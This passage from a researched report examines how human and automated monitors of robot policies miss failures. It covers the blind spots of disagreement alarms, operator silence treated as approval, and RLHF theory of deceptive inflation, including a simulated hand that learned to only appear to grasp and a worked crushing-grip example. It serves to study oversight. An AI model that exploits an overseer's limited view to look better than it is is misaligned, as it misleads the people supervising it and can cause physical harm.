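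| Cups | Main, all of the layer's numbers | 0.61 (0.32 to 0.85) | 1 |
| Cups | Best variant | 0.70 (0.49 to 0.90) | 1 |

The intervals for all the main monitors include 0.5, so these monitors may have been no better than chance. The team fixed the design of every variant in advance, but "best" means the one that scored highest, and a different design won on each task. The samples are also small, so catching eight of 11 failures is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 39% to 94%, and one false alarm in eight with a rate of up to 53%. With the cups, the best monitor caught eight of the 14 failures, but none of the four that involved the first cup, which ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

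In simulation, MIND caught 99% of π0.5's failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successes. The team attributes the difference between simulation and the real robot to the short recordings of failure on the real robot. When they cut another policy's simulated data down to the number of attempts used on the real robot, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00, so the number of attempts was probably not the main problem. Operators who stop failures promptly protect the robot but record little failure data for training the monitor.

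MIND also had trouble explaining failures, correctly identifying three of the eight stove failures that the team could check. Its main error was confusing a failure to grasp the lid with a failure to place it after grasping, because features for holding the lid were briefly active while the hand was empty. A "lid held" reading at that moment would have given an operator false information from inside the policy.

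A feature that accurately predicts an action may still be a poor way to control it. In simulation, forcing on a feature that normally accompanied movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in which π0.5 moved that way from 36% to 6%.

The monitor also learned from a narrow definition of failure, under which a run failed only if the robot did not finish the task. If the robot placed the lid but overheated its shoulder motor, the run would count as a success, and the monitor would learn to treat it as normal.

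### Failures without an alarm

The recovery program that Chen and colleagues built uses a simpler signal and does not read the network's internal activity. It gives the policy the same image and instruction twice, with different random noise, and compares the two proposed chunks. The disagreement score is

d = Σ γʰ Δₕ / Σ γʰ,

where Δₕ is the distance between the two proposals at step h of the plan, and a γ below 1 gives more weight to earlier steps. The program intervenes when d exceeds a threshold at two decisions in a row. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of the scores on training data fall below it.

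They measured how often this signal went off in simulated runs. The ranges in the table cover seven kinds of disturbance, such as changes in lighting or camera position.

| Policy | Test suite | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenPI | LIBERO-Plus | 78 to 100% | 9 to 43% |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Plus | 42 to 75% | 8 to 13% |
| LDA | RoboCasa | 47% | 30% |
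| SmolVLA | Meta-World | 24% | 8% |

Disagreement was always more common in failed runs, but with SmolVLA about three quarters of the failures raised no alarm. The figures may also overstate how well the method works, because a failed run can continue until time runs out, which gives it more chances to set off an alarm, and an alarm counts even if it comes after the damage.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with seven failed runs in which the alarm never went off. In one, the robot put butter down outside the basket. In others, it knocked a bowl out of place, got a bowl stuck against a drawer, pulled at a drawer from a bad angle, gripped a pot in the wrong place, picked up the wrong object or did something other than the instructed task. They chose these runs as examples, so the runs do not show how common each failure is.

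In all seven runs, the two proposals were too similar to set off the alarm. Both come from the same network and the same image, so they can share a mistake. If the network has mistaken one bowl for another, both proposals will send the arm to the wrong bowl. HG-DAgger compares several networks instead of two samples from one, but networks that learned from the same data can also share mistakes. For arms controlled by hand position, the score also leaves out rotation and gripper commands, so two proposals that follow the same path count as agreeing even if one drops the glass halfway.

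Agia addresses part of this problem with two monitors. The first compares successive plans where they overlap. If the policy plans 32 actions and executes five, the remaining 27 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 27 of the new one. A large difference between them suggests erratic behavior. But a robot can also get stuck or drift off course while its plans stay consistent, so the second monitor uses an AI model to judge progress from video. Together, the monitors detected over 97% of failures in Agia's tests with one family of policies. However, the second monitor depends on cameras, as the operator does, so both monitors and the operator could miss an overheated motor or an excessively tight grip.

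Someone who was watching and knew the instruction could have spotted some of the failures that Chen and colleagues describe, such as the butter outside the basket. A low disagreement score might make that person less likely to act. In the glass jar example, suppose an operator thinks a collision is 80% likely, then sees that the policy's proposals agree and lowers the estimate to 5%. The probability that the operator takes over falls from 88% to 4%, even if the proposals agree on a path through the jar.

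## How often silence means that the operator could not see

Cameras, network links, missing force signals and hidden internal states can all keep a hazard from the operator. How much this affects training depends on how often it happens, and on how often operators let hazards pass for other reasons. Four quantities are enough for a rough estimate:

- u is the share of segments in which the policy behaves unsafely.
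- v is the visibility rate, the share of unsafe segments whose evidence reaches the operator's feed in time to act.
- r is the chance that the operator takes over when that evidence arrives.
- f is the chance that the operator takes over during an acceptable segment.

The distinction between v and r depends on whether the display shows the hazard. A hazard that appears only on a camera the station isn't showing lowers v, while one that appears on the screen when the operator is looking elsewhere lowers r.

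Assume that operators never take over during an unseen hazard. An unsafe segment then leads to a takeover with probability vr and stays silent with probability 1 − vr, while an acceptable one stays silent with probability 1 − f. The unsafe share of all silence is therefore

u(1 − vr) / [u(1 − vr) + (1 − u)(1 − f)].

An unsafe segment can stay silent because the evidence never arrived, with probability 1 − v, or because it arrived and the operator did not act, with probability v(1 − r). The two add up to 1 − vr, so the part of unsafe silence that comes from missing information is

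(1 − v) / (1 − vr).

In practice, operators sometimes take over for an unrelated reason during a hazard they cannot see. If f is small, these takeovers hardly change the results.

### A thousand segments

Suppose that u is 5%, v is 60%, r is 90% and f is 2%. Of 1,000 segments, 50 are unsafe. The feed shows evidence of the hazard in 30 of these, and the operator takes over in 27. That leaves 23 unsafe silent segments. The operator could have caught the hazard in three of them, and the feed did not show it in the other 20. The operator also interrupts 19 of the 950 acceptable segments. The other 931 are silent, which brings the total to 954 silent segments.

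Although only 2.1% of the silence involves an unseen hazard, missing information accounts for 87% of the unsafe silence. A training method that treats silence as approval would count 46% of the robot's unsafe behavior as approved.

The table compares this case with two possible improvements: an operator who always acts on displayed evidence and a station that displays more evidence.

| Per 1,000 segments | v = 60%, r = 90% | v = 60%, r = 100% | v = 90%, r = 90% |
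|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, with a takeover | 27 | 30 | 40.5 |
| Unsafe and silent, evidence displayed | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Unsafe and silent, unseen | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| All silent segments | 954 | 951 | 940.5 |
| Unsafe share of silence | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Unsafe silence due to missing information | 87% | 100% | 53% |
| Unsafe behavior approved | 46% | 40% | 19% |

A perfectly attentive operator would still approve 40% of the unsafe behavior with the original display and 19% with the better one. With the better display, missing information and the operator's own misses contribute about equally to wrong approvals, so training the operator becomes more worthwhile.

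An average visibility rate can hide large differences between hazards. Suppose the 50 unsafe segments consist of 25 collisions, all visible, and 25 cases of excessive grip, of which the feed shows only 20%. The average is still 60%, and there are still 23 unsafe silent segments, but 20.5 of them involve excessive grip. Before we know whether the operator took over, a segment has a 2.5% chance of containing each hazard. Silence lowers the chance of a collision to about 0.3% but the chance of excessive grip only to 2.1%, so it is strong evidence against a collision but almost no evidence against excessive grip.

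An operator who cannot see grip force stays silent about both safe and dangerous grips, so silence over acceptable behavior isn't always approval either. If the feed would also have hidden a hazard in 40% of the acceptable segments, then in about 372 of the 931 where the operator stayed silent, the operator did not judge the behavior that mattered. Adding the 20 unseen hazards brings the total to 41% of all silent segments. Most of these segments would get the right label, but only because the robot happened to behave well.

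### Why takeover counts are not enough

The numbers in the example are invented, and a team can't work out the real numbers from a count of takeovers. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines a general intervention rate as the share of time steps with an active intervention, averaged over runs. This rate measures how often someone or something stepped in, but leaves out unsafe behavior that nobody interrupted.

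Two robots can have the same number of takeovers but different numbers of unsafe silent segments. The robot in the example has 46 takeovers per 1,000 segments. Suppose another robot behaves unsafely in 3% of segments, and its operator's feed shows every hazard. With the same r and f, its operator takes over in 27 of 30 unsafe segments and about 19 of 970 acceptable ones, for the same total of 46. But the first robot has 23 unsafe silent segments, compared with three for the second.

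A team that knows which segments were unsafe could calculate that operators took over in 54% of them, but that figure is the product of the visibility rate, v, and the response rate, r. It could come from a v of 60% and an r of 90%, or from a v of 90% and an r of 60%. In the first case, the team should improve the display. In the second, 18 of the 23 missed hazards were on the screen, and a better display would help less than a more alert operator. To separate v from r, the team has to find out what the operator's feed showed, or change the feed and see whether operators respond differently.

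### Full-information review

The most direct method is to have reviewers judge each segment in a random sample using all the cameras, force logs and internal readings. For every unsafe segment, they then watch a recording of the operator's display and decide whether it showed usable evidence in time. The recording has to include the original delays, freezes and camera choices, because the robot's own video may be clear at a moment when the operator's picture had frozen.

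The sample needs to include takeovers as well as silent segments. In the example, the display showed the hazard in only three of the 23 unsafe silent segments. A team that reviewed only those segments might report a visibility rate of 13%. The true rate is 60%, but most of the visible hazards led to takeovers, which the team did not review.

Few silent segments are unsafe, so reviewers need a large sample to estimate their share. A random sample of 500 silent segments from the example would contain about 12 unsafe ones, and the 95% interval for the unsafe share would run from about 1.4% to 4.1%. Reviewers can save effort by oversampling segments with high forces or near misses, as long as they correct for the oversampling when they calculate the overall share.

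Hindsight is another problem, because a reviewer who knows that a glass broke may find a warning in the video that no operator would have noticed. One solution is to cut off the operator's recording before the outcome, mix it with acceptable segments, and ask a separate group when they would take over. Even then, nobody can find a hazard that no sensor recorded, so a review will tend to underestimate unsafe silence and overestimate the visibility rate.

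Recording where an operator was looking can help explain why they said nothing about a hazard that was on the screen. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a tool that tracks a person's gaze over six video feeds, three from each of two robots. It matches the gaze to what each robot was doing, ignores glances shorter than 100 ms, and later replays selected shifts of gaze so that the person can explain them. The tool is meant to find out which robot behaviors attract or distract an operator, and the team did not use it to count missed hazards. But such a record would show whether an operator had looked at the right feed while a cup was tipping over. It would not prove whether they had noticed the cup, since people can look straight at something and miss it, or notice movement at the edge of their vision.

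### Matching force and clearance logs to takeovers

Another method takes less work because it uses measurements that the robot already records. The team sets a limit, such as a maximum grip force for a certain type of cup or a minimum distance between the arm and a person. Software then finds every moment when the robot broke the limit and checks whether the operator took over within a few seconds.

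Some takeovers will follow a hazard by coincidence, so the team also needs to check how often operators took over at comparable moments when the robot stayed within the limit. Suppose operators took over after six of 200 excessive grips and five of 200 normal ones. The takeovers are then almost unrelated to grip force, and the product vr for that hazard is close to zero. If operators had instead taken over after 108 of the excessive grips, they would have been catching about half of them.

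This method can cover every hour of operation, while a human review covers only a sample, but it works only for hazards that a sensor measures and the team can set a sensible limit for. A force that is safe for a saucepan could crush a tomato. The method also estimates only the product of v and r, so a low result doesn't show whether the operators lacked the evidence or ignored it.

### Staged faults

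The team can also create hazards on purpose. It might program the robot to squeeze a cheap cup too hard, or insert recorded faults into a session that the operator believes is live. The team then knows when each fault begins, so it doesn't have to search for rare failures or argue about which segments were unsafe.

Researchers can separate v from r by staging each fault in two versions. In one, the operator has the normal feed. In the other, the station also displays the evidence plainly, such as the measured grip force, but gives no warning that tells the operator what to do. If operators take over in 54% of faults with the normal feed and 90% with the added evidence, the estimated visibility rate is 54/90, or 60%. With 100 faults in each version, the 95% interval would be roughly 50% to 73%. The calculation assumes that every operator sees the added evidence and responds to it as they would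 to the same evidence in the normal feed.

The main weakness of staging faults is that frequent faults keep operators alert. An operator who has seen three faults in ten minutes will watch for the next one, but on an ordinary shift may see nothing wrong for hours. Staging faults less often gives a more realistic response rate but takes much longer. The team also has to keep the staged segments out of the training data, or a method that learns from silence will learn the faults that the operators missed.

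### Randomly assigning a fuller display

A team can avoid staging anything by adding force readings, another camera or the policy's next planned action to the normal display during randomly selected segments of ordinary work. Random assignment matters because operators who choose the fuller display might be more careful, or might switch it on only for difficult tasks.

Suppose operators take over in 6% of 1,000 segments with the normal display and 9% of 1,000 with the fuller one. The increase is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 5.3 points if the segments are independent. In that case, the extra information probably changed what the operators did.

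The display with added numbers has improved safety only if the extra takeovers, 30 per 1,000 segments, fall on unsafe segments. Operators may have caught cups about to break, a serious problem that they could not see on the normal display. But the numbers may instead have alarmed them into taking over when the grip was harmless. Reviewers therefore need to judge the segments from both groups with full information, preferably without knowing which display the operator had.

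The segments are unlikely to be fully independent either. Twenty segments from one run share an operator, a policy and a set of objects. If the correlation between segments in the same run is 0.1, the variance of the result grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The interval then runs from about −0.9 to 6.9 points, so it no longer excludes zero. Collecting more runs would narrow the interval far more than cutting the same runs into shorter segments.

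More information can also make operators worse at their job. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, tested whether a rear-view feed or sound helped people understand driving videos, and found that they understood the situation less well with the rear-view feed. In another experiment in the thesis, people made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree video in a headset instead of on a screen. An extra camera could therefore raise v while lowering r, and the number of takeovers would reflect only the combined effect. Even a fuller display that helps operators will not reveal every unseen hazard, because it also has blind spots.

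### Published rates from related work

No published study appears to have measured the visibility rate for people supervising a learned robot policy, or how often their silence means there was a hazard they could not see. The nearest figures come from other kinds of remote work.

The lowest miss rates come from an older study of unmanned ground vehicles, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*. One operator navigated while another watched a fence through a second camera. The vehicle moved at only 7 km/h, and about 100 events occurred in an hour, including obstacles, hazards on the fence and vehicle faults. The operators missed 3% of the obstacles and 2% of the fence hazards.

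Those rates suggest that remote operators can do very well when they know what to look for and have time to look. But all the missed obstacles were pitfalls, which are harder to identify than obstacles above the ground, such as logs, so the average rate is a poor guide to how often operators would miss a hole. The rates also come from a test in which events came about every 36 seconds, two people shared the work, and the vehicle was slow. Operators took an average of four seconds to identify an obstacle, during which the vehicle would have travelled nearly 8 m. They also lost time when the observer had to tell the navigator to stop.

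A comparison from air traffic control comes closer to isolating the effect of the video. Some airports can replace the view from the control tower with a panorama of camera images. *Model-Based Analysis of Two-Alternative Decision Errors in a Videopanorama-Based Remote Tower Work* (Fürstenau, Mittendorf and Friedrich, 2014) analyzes a field test in which controllers had to say which of two maneuvers an aircraft was making. Controllers using an early version of the video system did worse than those looking out of the tower windows. Both groups watched the same maneuvers at the same time, so differences in traffic cannot explain the result. Robot researchers could copy this design by having one person supervise over the link while another stands safely beside the robot, each with a separate takeover button. However, the controllers had to choose between two answers, while a robot supervisor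 who isn't sure can do nothing.

In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), ten people watched eight driving videos and described what was happening and what might happen next. One video showed an abandoned refuse truck at the side of the road, whose driver might have been walking further along. A minority of participants never mentioned the truck, and some participants misjudged how fast the car was going. Not mentioning the truck doesn't prove that a person missed it, especially as one participant reported 90% less than another. But the truck was in the picture, so anyone who did overlook it had a problem of attention or judgment, not visibility.

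*Body and Soul* (2026) reports how often a supervisor intervened in scenes that a robot failed, though the supervisor was an AI model overseeing the robot's policy. It intervened in 46 of the 48 test scenes that the robot failed both with and without supervision, so silence was not the main problem. The failure usually came in the recovery afterwards, such as during a second attempt to grasp an object. The supervisor also intervened in all 11 scenes that the policy had completed alone but failed under supervision. In one case, it may have mistaken normal work for a stall, since it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

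The figure of 46 out of 48 is not an estimate of vr for unsafe behavior, because a scene can fail without being dangerous, and an intervention can come too late or respond to something else. The count also leaves out failures that the supervisor prevented. But human studies could report the same kind of figure, and if they started from a list of unsafe segments, they would give a team most of what it needs to calculate the unsafe share of silence.

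### Silence while progress continues

Even with perfect visibility, operators would let some unsafe behavior pass in silence, because they do not respond equally to every fault. The human data in *Q-OIL* show how strongly takeovers were linked to slow progress. The participants, all familiar with teleoperation, watched a view of the whole workspace and a close-up of the gripper. Their 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, or single steps of recorded robot behavior.

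The *Q-OIL* team trained a separate program to estimate V(s), a value that rises as the robot gets closer to finishing the task. Progress over the last k steps is then

V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ).

The quality of the robot's current action was nearly identical in moments with and without takeovers. The team therefore modeled takeovers as having one probability when recent progress falls below a threshold and another when it does not. MILE, by contrast, models the decision to take over as depending on the action the operator expects next.

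In the data the team held back for testing, people intervened at about 8.4% of moments. The progress model flagged 61% of those moments, but people intervened at only 17.5% of all the moments it flagged. These figures imply that the model flagged about 29% of all moments, and that people intervened at about 4.6% of the rest. People were nearly four times as likely to intervene when the model flagged a stall, yet they left the robot alone in more than four fifths of those stalls.

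Operators may therefore stay silent about fast, unsafe movements even when they can see them clearly. *Q-OIL* doesn't test this, because its instructions to participants covered failure and slow progress, not injury.

The same data suggest that f may be higher than the 2% in the example. The human's action scored higher than the robot's on the learned measure of task value in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. A takeover is therefore weak evidence that the robot was doing something wrong at that moment. However, the measure covers only progress toward the goal, so it may undervalue corrections that made the robot safer.

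### Silence while the operator waits

Operators also stay silent because they expect the robot to solve the problem. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some experience of robotics or AI, and five had substantial experience. The screen showed a map, the robot's planned path, its camera feeds and status messages. They all watched the same four recorded runs, each with a staged failure, and could intervene once per run by giving the robot a new destination.

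Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to plain signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall. More experienced participants gave the robot more time because they knew it sometimes freed itself. One intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds for this reason. An expert who stays silent for ten seconds may therefore have seen the problem and be waiting, while a novice who does so more likely sees nothing wrong. A training method that treats silence as approval in both cases would make more labeling errors with the expert, even though the experts' interventions were more useful to the robot.

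In the third run, the robot never got stuck. Near the end, it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, which was inefficient but not dangerous. Only a few participants recognized and corrected the mistake. This fits the findings on progress, because the robot kept moving. The map and the planned path were on the screen, so a lack of information was probably not the main reason so few corrected it. However, each run ended as soon as a participant intervened, so anyone who had stepped in earlier never saw the mistake. The number who caught it is therefore not a detection rate.

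The groups were small, and the statistical test appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the difference between novices and experts look more certain than it is. Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect how good their decisions were. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experts 6.8 and the middle group 4.2. Yet the robot did not explore significantly more of the tunnels after novices intervened than when left alone.

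People can hesitate even when they are in the same room as the robot. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes an incident in which a team accidentally played a movement recorded on one robot on another robot, which had less space around it. For about ten seconds, the people present exchanged glances, shifted their bodies and made worried noises, but nobody spoke. Then someone pressed the stop button. They could see and hear the robot directly, so ordinary uncertainty about whether to act explains the silence better than missing information. As with other delayed takeovers, a training method that labeled only the last second as bad would treat the nine seconds before it as acceptable.

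Distance may add to this hesitation. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a review, warns that people who control vehicles remotely may feel detached and perceive less risk, partly because they are in no danger themselves. Some remote operators have said the work feels like a game. The review does not measure how often this leads to a missed hazard. If the effect is real, working remotely lowers r as well as v. A simple comparison between remote operators and people standing beside the robot would then overstate how much silence comes from missing information, because some of the remote operators' extra silence would come from perceiving less risk.

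### The Waymo school bus inquiry

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a case in which a remote worker gave a driverless Waymo car the wrong answer about a scene. Waymo's cars drive themselves but can ask a person for advice. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

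A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and stayed stopped until an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody crashed.

This was an explicit wrong answer, so it does not belong in a count of silence. It shows that a person can approve dangerous behavior from a distance even when the car's query identified the right hazard. In a training set, the answer would be a stronger label than silence even though it is equally wrong.

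The NTSB is still investigating the cause. Its preliminary account does not describe what the agent could see. The agent might have been unable to see the lights properly because they were blurred, hidden or outside the picture. Or the lights might have been clear on the screen, and the agent misread them or answered too quickly. Video from outside the car shows that the lights were on, but not whether the agent could see them clearly.

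Remote staff are also at most part of Waymo's problem with school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a query on November 9 into whether a software update had fixed the cars' behavior. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, although the company says it has received no citations since March. Without a recording of the agent's screen for each violation that involved remote assistance, investigators would have trouble telling how many of the agents' mistakes a better picture could have prevented.

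## What a policy learns from approval given without sight of the hazard

A robot can learn well from labels that contain some mistakes if the mistakes are random, but unseen hazards cause the same mistakes repeatedly. If the video never shows grip force, the operator approves every crushing grip, in this round of training and in all later ones.

### Errors that more data does not remove

Suppose operators take over in 2% of gentle grips, for reasons unrelated to grip force. At one station, the display shows grip force, but the operator is often distracted and takes over in only 60% of crushing grips. With enough data, a training method can still learn that crushing is much worse than gripping gently. At another station, the display doesn't show the force, and the operator takes over in only 2% of crushing grips. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.2% to 7% after 100 crushing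 grips and two takeovers, and from 1.7% to 2.3% after 10,000 grips and 200 takeovers. The extra data only strengthens the mistaken conclusion that the two grips are equally acceptable.

Asking ten operators to vote would not help if they all watched the same feed. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that current methods need people to label with near-optimal accuracy, and that inaccurate labels affect even methods designed for noisy labels.

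*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested what happens when an expert misses faults at random in a simulated moon landing. A software expert stopped the lander when it flew badly, but overlooked a random share of the steps where it should have intervened. The paper's method, RIFT, succeeded in 99% of runs when the expert overlooked nothing and in 95% when it overlooked 99% of those steps. If the expert misses a fault with probability p, the average penalty for the fault shrinks from −1 to −(1 − p). At p = 0.99 the penalty is −0.01, which still discourages the fault. For a hazard that the operator never sees, p is 1 and the penalty is zero.

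Random misses did hurt another method, RLIF, which rewards a policy for avoiding takeovers. It fell from 66% to 20% in the same test, with wide margins of error. The humanoid experiment by Zhu and colleagues showed that late takeovers do harm too.

### What EIL's guarantee covers

Spencer and colleagues prove that EIL, the method that labels silent steps as good enough, eventually finds a policy that does well by its own measure. After N rounds of training, at least one of the N policies satisfies

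expected penalty ≤ ε + γ.

The penalty measures how far the learned cost Q disagrees with the operator's labels in the situations the policy itself brings about. ε is the average penalty of the best single Q that could be chosen afterwards with all the data. γ, the average regret, is how much worse the actual sequence of policies did than that Q, and it approaches zero as N grows. The average penalty over all rounds is therefore at most ε + γ, and the best of the N policies can't be worse than the average.

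This result is useful because changing a policy also changes the data it encounters next. But the bound measures agreement with the labels, not harm. If the operator stays silent during crushing grips, a version of Q that correctly rated them as dangerous would incur a loss on every one. The theorem holds for any loss function of this form, including one built on wrong labels. The bound can even look better when a hazard is completely hidden, because labels that never contradict each other are easy to fit, and ε can be close to zero while the robot breaks glasses.

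Spencer and colleagues also tested an expert whose labels did contradict each other. In a simulated racing game, the policy had to learn to steer from screen pixels. The expert was a neural network that scored every action, and its scores decided how it drove and when it took over. It often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it passed some bad states as good and rejected some good ones. EIL and HG-DAgger learned fastest at first but then stopped improving. The final policy also depended heavily on the random settings at the start of training, since no single policy fitted the labels best. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice human might have a similar effect.

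Contradictory labels leave a penalty that training cannot remove, so engineers can tell that something is wrong. An unseen hazard would be harder to detect. An operator who never sees grip force ignores it every time, so the labels don't contradict each other over it.

Another of their simulations is closer to that case. They raised the expert's tolerance until it almost never took over, and the policy failed to learn because it received neither corrections nor demonstrations. A remote operator who is strict about collisions may still act like this tolerant expert when the danger is excessive force.

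### The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without writing down a formula for the goal. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to what they wanted. A program called a reward model learned to predict those choices, and the policy learned to get high scores from it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

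Another robot, trained to grasp objects, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People could mistake this for a real grasp because a single camera view shows depth poorly. Every approval of a false grasp then reinforced the behavior by raising the predicted reward for hand positions that looked right from that camera. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. OpenAI says this addressed the problem but gives no success rates from before or after the change.

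One misjudgment can affect much of a policy's training. For the backflip, the person spent less than an hour on feedback, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience. The reward model had to apply a small number of human choices to all of it.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a similar result. A simulated overseer could not tell whether the policy had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the policy learned to approach the ghost.

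### Apparent and true value

Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out the mathematics of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that includes the one used in the 2017 experiment and that companies use to train chatbots.

Let s be everything that happens in one run, G(s) the run's true value, or return, and O(s) the part that the operator sees. The operator then considers various runs s′ possible and gives each a probability B(s′ | O(s)). The run's apparent return is the average over those possibilities:

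G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

The operator in this model would judge every run correctly with a full view, so errors come only from mistaken beliefs about what happened. When comparing two recordings, the operator usually prefers the one with the higher apparent return, G_obs, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. With enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs up to a constant. It therefore trains the policy to maximize the average apparent return, J_obs, instead of the average true return, J.

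| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Overestimation error, E⁺ | max(0, G_obs − G), the amount by which a run looks better than it is |
| Underestimation error, E⁻ | max(0, G − G_obs), the amount by which a run looks worse than it is |
| Deceptive inflation | Compared with a reference policy, average E⁺ is higher and J_obs is higher |
| Overjustification | Compared with a reference policy, average E⁻ is lower and J is lower |

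A robot that stops after every grasp to turn the object in front of the camera is overjustifying if reassuring the operator is not worth the lost time. Deceptive inflation can arise if training favors behavior that looks better than it is, even when the policy has no intentions and no idea that an operator exists.

Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues applies when the same run always produces the same observations. If the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. This follows because, for any policy, J_obs − J equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. A worse policy can look better only if this difference is larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

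### Gentle and crushing grips

Suppose a gentle grip that holds the object is worth +1 and a crushing grip is worth −5. They look the same on video. When the operator sees an object held firmly, they think there is a 90% chance that the grip is gentle and a 10% chance that it is crushing. Any firm hold therefore looks worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

A gentle grip visibly drops the object 10% of the time, which is worth −1. A crushing grip never drops it. The averages for a policy that always uses one grip are:

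| Policy | Apparent value (J_obs) | True value (J) | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Always crushing | 0.4 | −5 | 5.4 | 0 |

RLHF would train the robot to crush what it grips, because the only difference the operator can see between crushing and gentle gripping is that crushing avoids drops, which the operator is right to dislike. This is deceptive inflation, since both overestimation and apparent value rise. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, though the robot explains nothing. Underestimation falls to zero only because no successful gentle grips remain for the operator to undervalue.

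Making the operator more suspicious does not solve the problem, because no level of suspicion makes gentle gripping look best. If the operator thinks a firm hold has probability p of being a crushing grip, the hold looks worth 1 − 6p. When p is below one third, crushing looks better than gentle gripping. When p is above one third, a firm hold looks worse than a drop, so gentle gripping looks better than crushing, but a policy that dropped everything would look better still.

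The operator's 10% estimate may have been accurate at the start, if one firm grip in ten was crushing. It becomes wrong as the policy changes, but the operator sees nothing on the video that would prompt a revision. Lang and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational operator who knew exactly what the policy did would not make this error. Here, that operator would know that every firm grip was crushing and would value each one at −5.

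### What feedback leaves undetermined

Ordinary RLHF assumes the operator sees everything. Lang and colleagues also ask how much a method could learn if it were given an exact model of the operator's beliefs.

In the grip example, comparisons with a drop would tell such a method that a firm hold looks worth 0.4. If g is the value of a gentle hold and c the value of a crushing one, it knows that

0.9g + 0.1c = 0.4.

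The true values, g = 1 and c = −5, fit this equation. So do g = 0 and c = 4, under which the robot's goal would be crushing. Lowering g by 1 and raising c by 9 changes none of the operator's choices, however many comparisons the method collects.

To state this in general, Lang and colleagues write the beliefs as a matrix **B**, with a row for every possible observation and a column for every possible run. Multiplying **B** by the true returns gives the apparent ones. The kernel of **B**, written ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that leaves all apparent returns the same. Another matrix, **Γ**, adds up the rewards for individual states into returns for whole runs, and its image, im **Γ**, contains every set of returns that some reward function could produce. The feedback then determines the true returns up to a constant and an element of

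ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**,

which they call the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the operator's limited view does not prevent the method from learning what they want.

A second kind of observation can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the robot also handles soft cups, whose shape makes the operator think a certain grip is equally likely to be gentle or crushing. If the two outcomes have the same values as before, the operator values that grip at 0.5g + 0.5c = −2. Together the two equations have one solution, g = 1 and c = −5. In Lang and Forré's general version of this condition, the ambiguity disappears when the operator's beliefs across all observations vary enough to separate every combination of features that can occur.

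Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four small software-installation problems, in which the operator saw only a log file and the policy could hide error messages or print long reports. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four. A version that knew the operator's beliefs found it in three, but in the fourth the policy still hid errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. These results are a proof of concept. They used a simulated operator and gave the method that operator's exact choice probabilities and beliefs.

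Real operators' beliefs are much harder to obtain. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity. They also acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex scene. Lang and Forré suggest modeling beliefs about broader features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball, and treating feedback as a judgment of what the person thought they saw. Under this method, approval of a false grasp in the 2017 experiment would have counted as evidence that the person wanted a real one. Lang and Forré call exact belief models unrealistic and propose approximating them with large pretrained AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

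### From comparisons to takeovers

These theorems may not apply to a teleoperated robot, because they concern people who compare two finished recordings, whereas an operator watches one robot in motion and decides whether to interrupt it. An operator who takes over changes what happens next and usually demonstrates something better. Not intervening gives less information than a comparison does, because it shows only that the operator found the behavior acceptable.

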